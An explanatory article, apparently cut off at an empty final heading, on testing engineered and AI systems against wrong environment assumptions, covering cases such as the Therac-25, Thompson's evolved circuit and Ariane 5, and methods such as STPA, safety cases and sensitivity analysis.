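# Testing AI systems against wrong assumptions about their environment

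## How a design comes to depend on assumptions about its environment

Testing an AI system against wrong assumptions about its environment means checking whether it still does its job when its surroundings differ from what its designers expected. Every such system is developed in a restricted setting, such as a simulator, a store of old patient records, a sandbox with dummy tools or a well-lit laboratory. The designers write down some of their assumptions about that setting but never notice others. The system depends on both kinds, and a test in the same setting cannot show how much. Most of the methods for finding this out are older than present-day AI and come from control engineering, software operations, medicine and decision research.

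### System, environment and requirement

The usual way to state the problem comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two computer scientists, separated three descriptions that people tend to run together. S describes the system, E describes its surroundings, and R, the requirement, describes what people want to be true in the world. The designers' claim is then

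S, E ⊨ R

which reads: whenever S and E both hold, R holds too. E has to be there because R is rarely about the machine alone. Kang (2021), in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, gives the example of an infusion pump. The requirement concerns the medicine that reaches the patient. The pump's software can only act on the numbers that somebody types in, so the claim holds only if E contains the statement that the operator enters the prescription correctly.

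E is the environment model, which may be explicit or implied. Each statement in it that must hold for the system to meet its requirement is an environment assumption, and the conditions it describes are the nominal conditions. The actual environment is E′, and the difference between the two is a deviation, which Kang writes as Δ = E′ − E. For a network, this can be a literal subtraction, such as the number of milliseconds by which latency exceeds its expected value. The notation is looser for a human operator, where Δ stands for the actions missing from E. The system's tolerance is the set of deviations for which S, E′ ⊨ R still holds, and researchers can compute it exactly for some systems that they model as state machines. The operational design domain has a narrower purpose, which is to state the conditions in which the maker intends the system to operate.

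A small change in an operator's behavior can make a safe design unsafe, as an example from medical devices without AI shows. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose design faults led to fatal overdoses. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) model a similar machine in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*. The operator presses X for X-rays or E for an electron beam, Enter to confirm, and B to fire. X-ray mode delivers roughly 100 times the current, so a part called the spreader must be in place to weaken the beam. A model checker (a program that explores every state the model can reach) confirms that the spreader is always in place when needed if the operator presses the keys in that order. But if the operator presses X by mistake, goes back with the Up key, and then presses E, Enter and B, the machine can fire the X-ray beam with the spreader out of place because it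 is still switching modes when B arrives.

The only error was in E, since the software is the same in both runs and the verification contained no mistake. In the redesign that Zhang and colleagues describe, the B key works only after the switch is complete, so the new system S′ meets R under both E and E′. That repair deals with one deviation. As Kang points out, each protective mechanism adds cost and complexity, and no practical system will withstand every deviation, so designers have to choose which ones to protect against.

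### What the design takes for granted

Designers usually give some thought to the visible part of the environment, such as the roads, the patients or the users' questions. The low-level environment is the layer beneath this that they take for granted: hardware, network, sensors, timing, tool interfaces and configuration. Task descriptions seldom mention the assumptions about this layer.

A robot's controller may depend on each camera image arriving within 20 milliseconds. If the images arrive later, the robot steers according to where objects used to be. A clinical model that predicts kidney failure may depend on every laboratory reporting creatinine, a waste product in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. A hospital that uses micromoles per litre sends numbers about 88 times as large for the same blood. A language-model agent, which acts through software tools, may treat an empty search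 result as meaning that no file matches. If the search tool also returns an empty list when it times out, the agent will report that a document does not exist even though the search did not finish.

The model's own reasoning does not have to be at fault in any of these cases. Kang makes a related criticism of machine learning research, much of which tests whether a classifier's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Those changes have causes in the environment, such as a knocked camera, snowfall, or someone tampering with a road sign. Engineers cannot tell which input changes are worth testing until they have listed the likely deviations in the environment.

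### Four ways to get the environment wrong

An invented delivery robot, which carries medicines along hospital corridors, can illustrate all four.

A parameter error is a wrong value for a quantity that the environment model contains. Suppose the simulator gives the floor a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the real polished floor has a coefficient of 0.4. The shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, this distance is 19 centimetres in the simulator and 29 centimetres in the corridor.

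A model has a structural error when it leaves out a variable, event or connection that exists in reality. For example, the real building has glass doors but the simulated one doesn't, and the robot's scanner laser passes straight through glass. Even an engineer who varies every number in the model will miss this error, because no setting of friction, speed or sensor noise adds a glass door.

The third error is treating conditions as independent when they tend to occur together. Say the designers correctly estimate that the lift is out of service on one trip in 100, and that the robot sets out with a low battery on one trip in 100. They multiply these figures and expect both at once on one trip in 10,000, which they accept. But a power fault stops both the lift and the charging dock. If power faults cause half of the lift's outages, the two conditions coincide on at least one trip in 200,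 fifty times as often as the designers calculated.

Lastly, the environment can change after the test. The wireless network may serve a dozen devices on the day of acceptance and hundreds two years later, so the robot's messages arrive late. The model again has a wrong value or a missing element, but the cause affects the remedy because the model was right when the engineers checked it, and more testing before launch would not have caught the error.

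### Why optimisation makes it worse

A human designer can often get away with a slightly wrong model, because the design happens not to depend on the part that is wrong. Optimisation makes this much less likely. A design's score in the model is its real performance plus an error that varies from design to design. A search that keeps the highest score therefore favours large positive errors as much as good performance, and the more designs it tries, the more it finds with such errors.

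The best-known demonstration is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had an evolutionary algorithm design directly on a chip. He reported the result at a conference in 1996, and the printed account is Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, an array of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it, which 1,800 bits describe completely. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible for a circuit with no clock and no outside components, in which a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude shorter than the periods it had to distinguish.

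The algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating the better ones. At first, small frequency-dependent effects in the measuring electronics raised the scores of circuits that merely copied input to output, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson added two calibration constants that brought their score to zero. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

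The evolved circuit was hardly digital. Logic cells are groups of transistors that designers normally keep fully on or fully off. Here the cells fed back into one another without a clock, and during the intermediate generations they produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Thompson then froze cells one at a time to see which mattered, and found that 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet performance fell when he froze them. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet freezing it degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The logic diagram shows no such connection, so using the diagram as the environment model would be a structural error.

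The circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When a 60-watt bulb beside the chip raised the temperature to 43 °C, the output for one tone began to flicker. The output for the other tone began to flicker at 23.5 °C, on a cool evening with the laboratory windows open. Thompson also moved the evolved population to a different region of the same chip, where the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. But when he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip. Neither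 a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips ever reproduced its behaviour.

The test conditions, including the room's temperature, served as the environment model for Thompson's circuit, since nobody had written one. The circuit is a slightly awkward example of a design exploiting errors in a model, because it was tested on a real chip rather than in a simulator. The false assumption was that one corner of one chip could represent all the others. Thompson regarded the freedom to use the chip's physical effects as the method's attraction, because it produced a very small circuit. He saw the lack of engineering tolerance as the problem still to solve.

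Other evolved circuits also came to depend on their environment. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that researchers trying to evolve an oscillator instead got a radio, which passed the hum of a nearby computer straight through to the oscilloscope. The oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) met the fitness goal by aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slower one because the instrument samples it too rarely. Their frequencies also varied with the temperature and the piece of silicon.

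In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then took an oscillator that had evolved on one chip and tried it on three others. It gave no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. The two circuits did different jobs and very few chips were tested, but the contrast suggests that ordinary variation between chips does not explain the failures by itself, and that selection on a single chip had made the evolved circuit sensitive to that variation.

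As a remedy, Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a design that worked on all of them could do well. He warned that success was not certain, because nobody can expose a circuit to every possible combination of conditions. Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus that followed, the "Evolvatron", which exposed circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they evolved. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) address the problem.

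The same weakness appears in robot learning, where Muratore and colleagues describe it as simulation optimisation bias. Engineers train a controller in a finite number of simulated worlds, each with its own friction, masses and delays, and keep the controller with the best average score. That score is too high on average, even if every simulated world is realistic. In an invented example, floors are slippery or rough with equal probability. Controller A scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, B does the reverse, and C scores 6 on both. In the long run, A and B average 5 and C averages 6. Engineers who train in one randomly drawn world will always pick A or B and report a score of 10, although the controller they picked will average only 5.

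In general, let J(θ, ξ) be the score of design θ in world ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n worlds drawn at random. Then

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ, ξ)]

where E[·] here stands for an average over random draws and each maximum runs over all designs. The winner in the sample scores at least as well there as the truly best design does, and the truly best design's sample score is right on average. The winner's own long-run score, meanwhile, cannot exceed that of the best design. More worlds help. With two draws in the example, the engineers see one floor of each kind half the time and then choose C, so the average reported score falls from 10 to 8 while the average real score rises from 5 to 5.5. Thompson's ten chips are the same cure in hardware. The cure presupposes, however, that the sample comes from the conditions the system will really meet. If no simulated corridor has a glass door,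 a thousand corridors are no better than ten.

### The order of the checks

Engineers usually begin with the checks that need the fewest resources. On paper, they use sensitivity analysis, listing the environment assumptions and calculating how much the result changes when one of them is wrong. In simulation, they can use falsification, where a program searches for conditions that make the system violate its requirement. On the running system, they use fault injection, deliberately causing errors in its components or surroundings, such as a dropped message or a dead sensor, and observing the response. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the assumptions, can take place at any of these points. In the real world, engineers may use staged deployment. This starts with shadow running, where the system receives real inputs and they record its outputs without acting on them, and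 moves on to gradual release, where it has real effects for a small share of users or places first. During operation, a run-time monitor keeps checking whether the assumptions still hold. Each step relies less on the environment model than the one before, but failures have more serious consequences, which is a reason to find parameter errors early. Something missing from the model, such as a glass door that nobody thought of, may well go unnoticed until the robot reaches it.

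## Finding the assumptions and writing them down

Engineers cannot test an assumption until somebody has stated it. Some assumptions go unstated because they never occurred to anyone, as with the glass door. Others were clear to the engineers who made them, but later teams overlooked them. The usual example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which involved conventional software rather than AI.

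### An assumption that held for the previous rocket

On 4 June 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function, which aligned the sensors before launch, gave meaningful results only on the ground but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without a fresh alignment of 45 minutes or more, a feature used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets could share software.

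The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers knew that such conversions could overflow and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

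The number overflowed in the backup unit at 36.7 seconds and in the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. Both units shut down, as their specification required. The designers had expected only random hardware failures, which were unlikely to hit both units, but the units ran identical software. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits.

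The project had several chances to recheck the assumption. Its partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure. The justification for leaving the variable unprotected was missing from the source code and hard for outside reviewers to find in the large amount of documentation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use, and give justification documents the same attention as code.

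### Stating the operating conditions

The most direct way to begin such a list is to write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to do this for automated vehicles. Engineers start with broad groups of operating conditions, such as scenery, weather and other road users, follow each group down a hierarchy to measurable attributes, and state which values lie inside the domain. For example, the domain of a hypothetical campus shuttle might be paved roads with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour, rainfall of up to 5 millimetres per hour, and daylight. Giving the rainfall limit as a number lets anyone check it with a rain gauge, while people could disagree about what counts as "light rain".

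The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under stated conditions, known as levels 3 and 4. ISO notes that a level 5 vehicle has an unlimited domain. The *Fact Sheet* from prostep ivip, an industry association, adds that buyers and regulators can refer to the same attributes when they set minimum requirements. But the standard doesn't cover basic test procedures for the attributes or how to monitor them. The shuttle's makers could therefore complete their definition without knowing whether the shuttle works in 5 millimetres of rain or how it would detect 6 millimetres.

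Engineers also have to turn a statement of conditions into deviations they can test. Kang suggests borrowing the guide words of the hazard and operability study, a method from safety engineering. Suppose the statement is that a network delivers messages with an average latency of 50 milliseconds. Applying MORE gives a slower network, and applying NOT gives a message that never arrives. Engineers can vary human actions in a similar way. If the expected sequence is s₁as₂, where a is one action and s₁ and s₂ are the actions before and after it, then s₁s₂ omits the action and s₁aas₂ repeats it. A program can generate tests from these patterns.

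### Working back from losses

The operational design domain describes the surroundings first and leaves the consequences for later. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts with the consequences. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps and applies them to an aircraft's automatic brakes.

The analysts first list the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. A hazard must be something the designers can influence. For instance, they can prevent a chemical plant from releasing toxic gas, but they can't control the wind that carries it to a town. One hazard for the brakes is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing. The analysts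 invert this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the aircraft must slow down at a stated rate within a stated time.

The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. Commands run down from the crew through the brake controller to the brakes, and feedback runs back up. Every controller has a process model, which is the information about the aircraft's state that it bases its commands on. Analysts sometimes find a flaw just by drawing this diagram, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

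Next, they go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions. A hazard may result from giving a command or from not giving it, from giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or from stopping the action too soon or continuing it too long. Each entry must include the context, as in "the controller brakes during a normal take-off", which is clearly unsafe. Without the context, a reader couldn't tell whether braking was safe.

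In the last step, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. Suppose the automatic brake does nothing after landing because its process model still shows the aircraft in flight. The controller infers touchdown from wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. On a flooded runway the wheels can slide without turning, and in a crosswind the aircraft may not settle evenly. The analysts can now write down the design's unstated assumption that the wheels turn and bear weight within a certain number of seconds after every touchdown.

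Leveson and Thomas describe two accidents in which a similar assumption failed for thrust reversers, which slow a jet by redirecting its engines' thrust. Software keeps the reversers locked until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. One jet slid on a very wet runway with its reversers still locked and ran off the end. In 2012 a Tupolev made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow, and the weight switches did not respond. The pilots increased engine power, expecting the reversers to open, and the aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment. The designers had not allowed for such a landing, and the accident did not require any component to fail.

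Numbers in the requirements can also reveal assumptions. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft, had to work with up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. That figure came from a forecast that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it in the following 20 years, which gave a date for rechecking the assumption. Other assumptions are about people. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, the design of the control structure rested on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS when it contradicted the controller, and that their airline would train them to do so. But the night shift had been working with one controller for a while, and the training had been missing for a long time. Nobody seems to have checked the training or been responsible for checking it.

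Researchers have recently applied STPA to language models. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose deriving safety requirements from the hazards in an agent's workflow and expressing them as enforceable rules on data flows and the order of tool calls. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a language-model tool that itself performs STPA. The hazards included a model call missing from the log, two results attributed to different model versions, and a rule set that changed between runs. All three concern the layer around the model rather than the quality of its analysis.

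The last step of STPA, building scenarios, depends most on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives it a more formal structure, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Language models can also suggest scenarios. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a study of frontier AI deployment, one model proposed scenarios for each unsafe action and another grouped them. The researchers reviewed the output by hand and treat the scenarios as candidates, because a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

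### Arguing from the assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its claims rest on narrower claims, which rest on evidence and assumptions. Writing a safety case uncovers assumptions because the writer has to explain why the evidence supports each claim. For the hospital delivery robot, the claim might be that it stops before it touches an obstacle. The evidence is a trial in which its scanner detected all 500 objects and the robot stopped within 29 centimetres each time. The trial supports the claim only if its objects and floor resembled those in the hospital.

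The next step is to look for defeaters, which are findings that would give a reader reason to reject the argument. A defeater can contradict the claim, as when the robot bumps into a trolley. It can discredit the evidence, for example if a technician polished the scanner before every run. Or it can show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound and the robot hasn't been seen to fail. If none of the 500 objects was made of glass, the perfect score is genuine but irrelevant to glass doors. Writing down possible defeaters beforehand helps the testers know what to look for and makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. People can find more defeaters by deliberately arguing that a plan will fail, as in a premortem or when playing devil's advocate.

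### What an entry contains

The statements that all three methods produce become useful when somebody can act on them. Leveson and Thomas record the assumption, how and when to check it, and the action to take if it proves false. They want that action settled in advance because people tend to play down a warning that conflicts with their other goals. A complete entry also includes the requirement that depends on the assumption, the range in which the assumption holds, an owner, and an expiry condition, which can be a date or an event. For the Ariane variable, the event would have been a new trajectory.

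The table shows six entries for an invented coding agent, a language model that repairs a company's software. It edits files in a container (an isolated workspace), runs tests on a shared server, and requests an engineer's approval before altering a live database. The figures are illustrative.

| Area | Assumption and range | Requirement that rests on it | Check, and action on failure | Owner | Expires |
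|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reach | The container can reach the code repository and the package store, and nothing else | Source code stays inside the company | Try ten outside addresses and an outside name lookup before each run; if one succeeds, do not start | Platform team | At any firewall change, or after 90 days |
| Clock | The container's clock is less than 1 second behind the test server's | Test results describe the newest code | Compare clocks before each build; if the gap is larger, rebuild every file | Platform team | With each new container version |
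| Tool schema | Version 3 of the search tool returns an error on a timeout, and an empty list only when nothing matches | The agent deletes only code that nothing else uses | Force a timeout in a test; if the list comes back empty, block deletions | Developer-tools team | With each release of the tool |
| Permissions | The agent's credentials can write only to its own branches of the code | No change reaches customers without review | Try to write to a protected dummy branch every day; if it works, revoke the credentials | Security team | After 30 days, when the credentials do |
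| Load | At most 20 agents share the test server | A failed test means faulty code rather than a slow server | Count the active agents; make the twenty-first wait | Test-server team | When the test suite has grown by 10% |
| Human response time | On weekdays from 9:00 to 18:00, an engineer answers within 15 minutes, for up to 5 requests an hour | No database change stays half-finished for over 30 minutes | Review response times weekly; if they are too long, start no database changes | Head of the on-call rota | When the rota changes |

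A wrong clock can make an agent's test results misleading. Many build tools use timestamps to identify files that have changed since the last build, and recompile only those. If the container's clock is slow, a newly edited file can appear older than that build. The tool then skips the file, the tests run on the old code, and the agent reports that its repair works.

Comparing the entries also reveals a conflict. The load entry allows 20 agents. If each asks for approval once an hour, the engineer receives 20 requests an hour, four times as many as the last entry allows. Each figure is reasonable by itself, and the teams that own the two figures might never have compared them.

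### Known and unknown conditions

Even a careful list of assumptions contains only what somebody thought of. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on road vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them is faulty, therefore divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For the campus shuttle, drizzle might be known and harmless, and dense fog known and hazardous. Low sun reflected from a wet manhole cover might be an unknown hazard, and festival bunting across the road might be unknown and harmless. The makers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They reduce the known one by changing the design or restricting where the shuttle may go. They reduce the unknown one by searching for hazards through analysis, varied tests and driving in real conditions, and each discovery moves a scenario into the known areas. The assumption list records these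 discoveries, but nobody can tell from it how many hazards remain unknown.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. A listed assumption can therefore still be challenged after launch. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument, one that covers data as well. A developer has to set requirements for the training and test sets, so an assumption such as "the training images include snow" becomes a claim that needs evidence.

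### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence is more mixed. STPA is usually compared with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each component could fail and what would follow. Another alternative is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it.

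Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three with 21 students, randomly divided into three teams of seven. Most of the students had little experience with safety analysis. Each team used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training per method and two hours for each task, and each team then merged its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements.

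| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA scored highest on both measures and took the longest. Its average share of the requirements was 36% larger than FMEA's, but the teams spent 23% more time on it, so its advantage per minute was about 10%. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this share recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find, but they divide by everything the three methods reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either the methods found no requirements in common, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. The figures therefore show which method produced longer lists, but not how much STPA found that the others missed.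 They also don't measure agreement between analysts, because each team handed in a single merged list.

Other comparisons reach different conclusions. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system for cars and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions can fail. In case studies like these, it is hard to separate the effect of the analysts' skill from that of the method.

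A blind study gives firmer evidence. The organisers choose a system that has already had an accident, don't tell the analysts about it, and see which method leads them to the cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions such a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, on a high-pressure coolant injection system. According to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA found the cause in some such cases. Because the cause is already known, the analysts' results can be checked against a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's list. However, finding the cause of one past accident is weak evidence that a method will find hazards that haven't yet caused an accident.

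No comparison can measure what fraction of all hazards a method finds, because nobody has the full list. The total can be roughly estimated from the overlap between two analysts' findings, using a technique that biologists use to count animals. If two analysts working separately find n₁ and n₂ hazards, of which m are the same, the total is about n₁n₂/m. With 20 and 15 hazards and 10 in common, the estimate is 30. The analysts have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Analysts who trained together and read the same documents tend to notice the same things, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes hazards that neither analyst could have thought of.

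## Sensitivity analysis: how much a wrong assumption costs

Engineers rarely have time to check every assumption on their list with equal care. Sensitivity analysis helps them tell which errors would make the system violate its requirement and which would hardly change the result. It needs only a formula or a simulator.

### A robot that has to stop

Take an invented parcel robot that drives on roads at 15 metres per second and detects obstacles 30 metres ahead. It continues at full speed for a reaction time t while its computer processes the image, and then it brakes. Its stopping distance is

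d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The second term is the hospital robot's braking formula, where v is speed and μ is the friction coefficient. The designers assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7. Under these assumptions, the robot travels 7.5 metres before braking and 16.4 metres while braking. The total is 23.9 metres, which leaves about 6 metres to spare.

The quickest check is a local derivative, the rate at which the result changes as one quantity moves slightly from its assumed value. Here ∂d/∂t = v, so each extra tenth of a second adds 1.5 metres. For friction, ∂d/∂μ = −v²/(2μ²g), or about −23.4 metres per unit, so a coefficient that is lower by 0.1 adds about 2.3 metres. If engineers have a simulator but no formula, they can estimate the derivatives by running it once at the assumed values and once more with each input slightly changed, which takes k + 1 runs for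 k inputs.

A derivative is reliable only near the point where the engineers calculate it. Braking distance rises more and more steeply as friction falls, but an estimate based on the derivative rises in a straight line. With that estimate, the robot can stop in time until the friction coefficient drops to 0.44, while the full formula puts the limit at 0.51.

Engineers can avoid this mistake with one-at-a-time variation, which means giving each input a substantially different value and recalculating while the other inputs keep their assumed values. If friction is 0.6, the robot needs 26.6 metres. If the reaction time is 0.8 seconds, it needs 28.4 metres. Both results are acceptable, but with both errors together the robot needs 31.1 metres and hits the obstacle. The friction error uses 2.7 metres of the 6 metres of spare distance and the reaction-time error uses 4.5, so together they exceed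 it.

Varying one input at a time can even make an important input look harmless. Suppose the reaction time could be anything up to 0.9 seconds. With friction at 0.7, the robot stops in 29.9 metres even at the slowest reaction time, so an engineer might conclude that a slow reaction can't cause a collision. With friction at 0.6, any reaction time above 0.73 seconds causes one.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With two values per input, 10 inputs give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million. Engineers therefore test a sample of them.

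### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris published a cheap way of doing this in 1991. Engineers first rescale every input so that its range runs from 0 to 1. They pick a random starting point, run the model, change one input by a fixed step Δ and run it again. They leave that input at its new value, change the next one, and continue until they have changed them all. The elementary effect of input i is

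EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

With k inputs, one path takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each input. The engineers repeat this from r random starting points, which takes r(k + 1) runs, and calculate the average and the standard deviation of each input's effects. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so later researchers replaced it with the average of the absolute values, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) explains.

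In the parcel robot example, reaction time ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 seconds and friction from 0.4 to 0.8, and each step is two-thirds of the range. The elementary effect of reaction time is 9 metres wherever the path starts, so its standard deviation is zero. The effect of friction is −17.2 metres when the path starts at the slippery end of the range and −10.8 metres when it starts one-third of the way up. The average size of this effect is 14 metres, and its standard deviation is about 3 metres. Friction therefore matters more than reaction time, and its effect depends on its starting value.

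A large standard deviation in Morris screening doesn't show why an input's effect varies. The input may have a curved effect, as friction does here, or its effect may depend on another input. The averages also rank the inputs without giving their exact shares. Many engineers therefore use Morris screening to discard unimportant inputs before a more computationally demanding analysis. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) describes this as the usual practice. The serious mistake at this stage is discarding an input that matters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) mentions a variant that reduces this risk by using extra runs to test the inputs that seem to have little influence.

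### Sobol indices

The more expensive analysis usually calculates Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

To calculate the numerator, we average the output y over all the other inputs for each value of xᵢ, then take the variance of those averages. The denominator is the variance of y when all the inputs vary. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of xᵢ would remove 70% of the variance in y, on average.

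If the robot's reaction time is uniform between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds and friction is independently uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, the reaction part of the stopping distance has a variance of 6.75 square metres and the braking part 16.07. The first-order indices are therefore about 0.30 for reaction time and 0.70 for friction.

Engineers have to estimate the indices by running the simulator. They draw two lists of N random settings. For each input, they copy the first list and replace that input's column with the column from the second. They then run the simulator on every list and compare the outputs to estimate how much the output depends on each input. This takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, and N is often in the hundreds or thousands. For a building model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts the minimum at 14,000 runs, about a hundred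 times as many as a Morris analysis.

The same runs also give a total index for each input, which includes its interactions with the others. An interaction is the part of a combined effect that remains after subtracting the separate effects. The robot's first-order indices add up to 1, so its stopping distance involves no interactions. Two individually tolerable errors still caused a collision together because the requirement concerns whether the distance exceeds 30 metres, while the indices above describe the distance itself.

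About 39% of the settings in these ranges end in a collision. If the output is 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe stop, friction alone now accounts for 58% of the variance, reaction time alone for 13%, and their interaction for the remaining 29%. An engineer who wants to know about failures should therefore analyse the pass-or-fail result as well as the quantity that determines it.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs they need by using an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the real model. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) tests this on a model of material strength with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same sensitivity indices as a direct calculation from two million. The direct calculation was unreliable with 1,000 runs and outperformed the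 emulator only with tens of thousands. These results come from a single, fairly smooth model. An emulator might do worse on a system that fails abruptly in a small region of its inputs, because the runs used to fit it may not include the failure.

Standard Sobol indices also require independent inputs, but real inputs are often related. Rain makes the road slippery and might also blur the camera image, so the robot takes longer to recognise an obstacle. If the slowest reactions always came with the lowest friction, the standard deviation of the stopping distance would rise from 4.8 to 6.6 metres, even with the same ranges of reaction time and friction. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide the joint effects of related inputs among those inputs,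 so that the shares still add up to the total.

| Method | What the engineers must supply | Runs for k inputs | Runs for 10 inputs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local derivatives | Assumed values | k + 1 | 11 | Curved effects and combinations |
| One-at-a-time variation | Assumed values and ranges | 2k + 1 | 21 | Combinations |
| Morris screening | Ranges | r(k + 1) | 110, if r = 10 | Exact shares, and whether a varying effect is a curve or an interaction |
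| Sobol indices | A probability distribution for each input | N(k + 2) | 12,000, if N = 1,000 | Dependence between inputs, and rare failures that add little variance |

### What analysts do in practice

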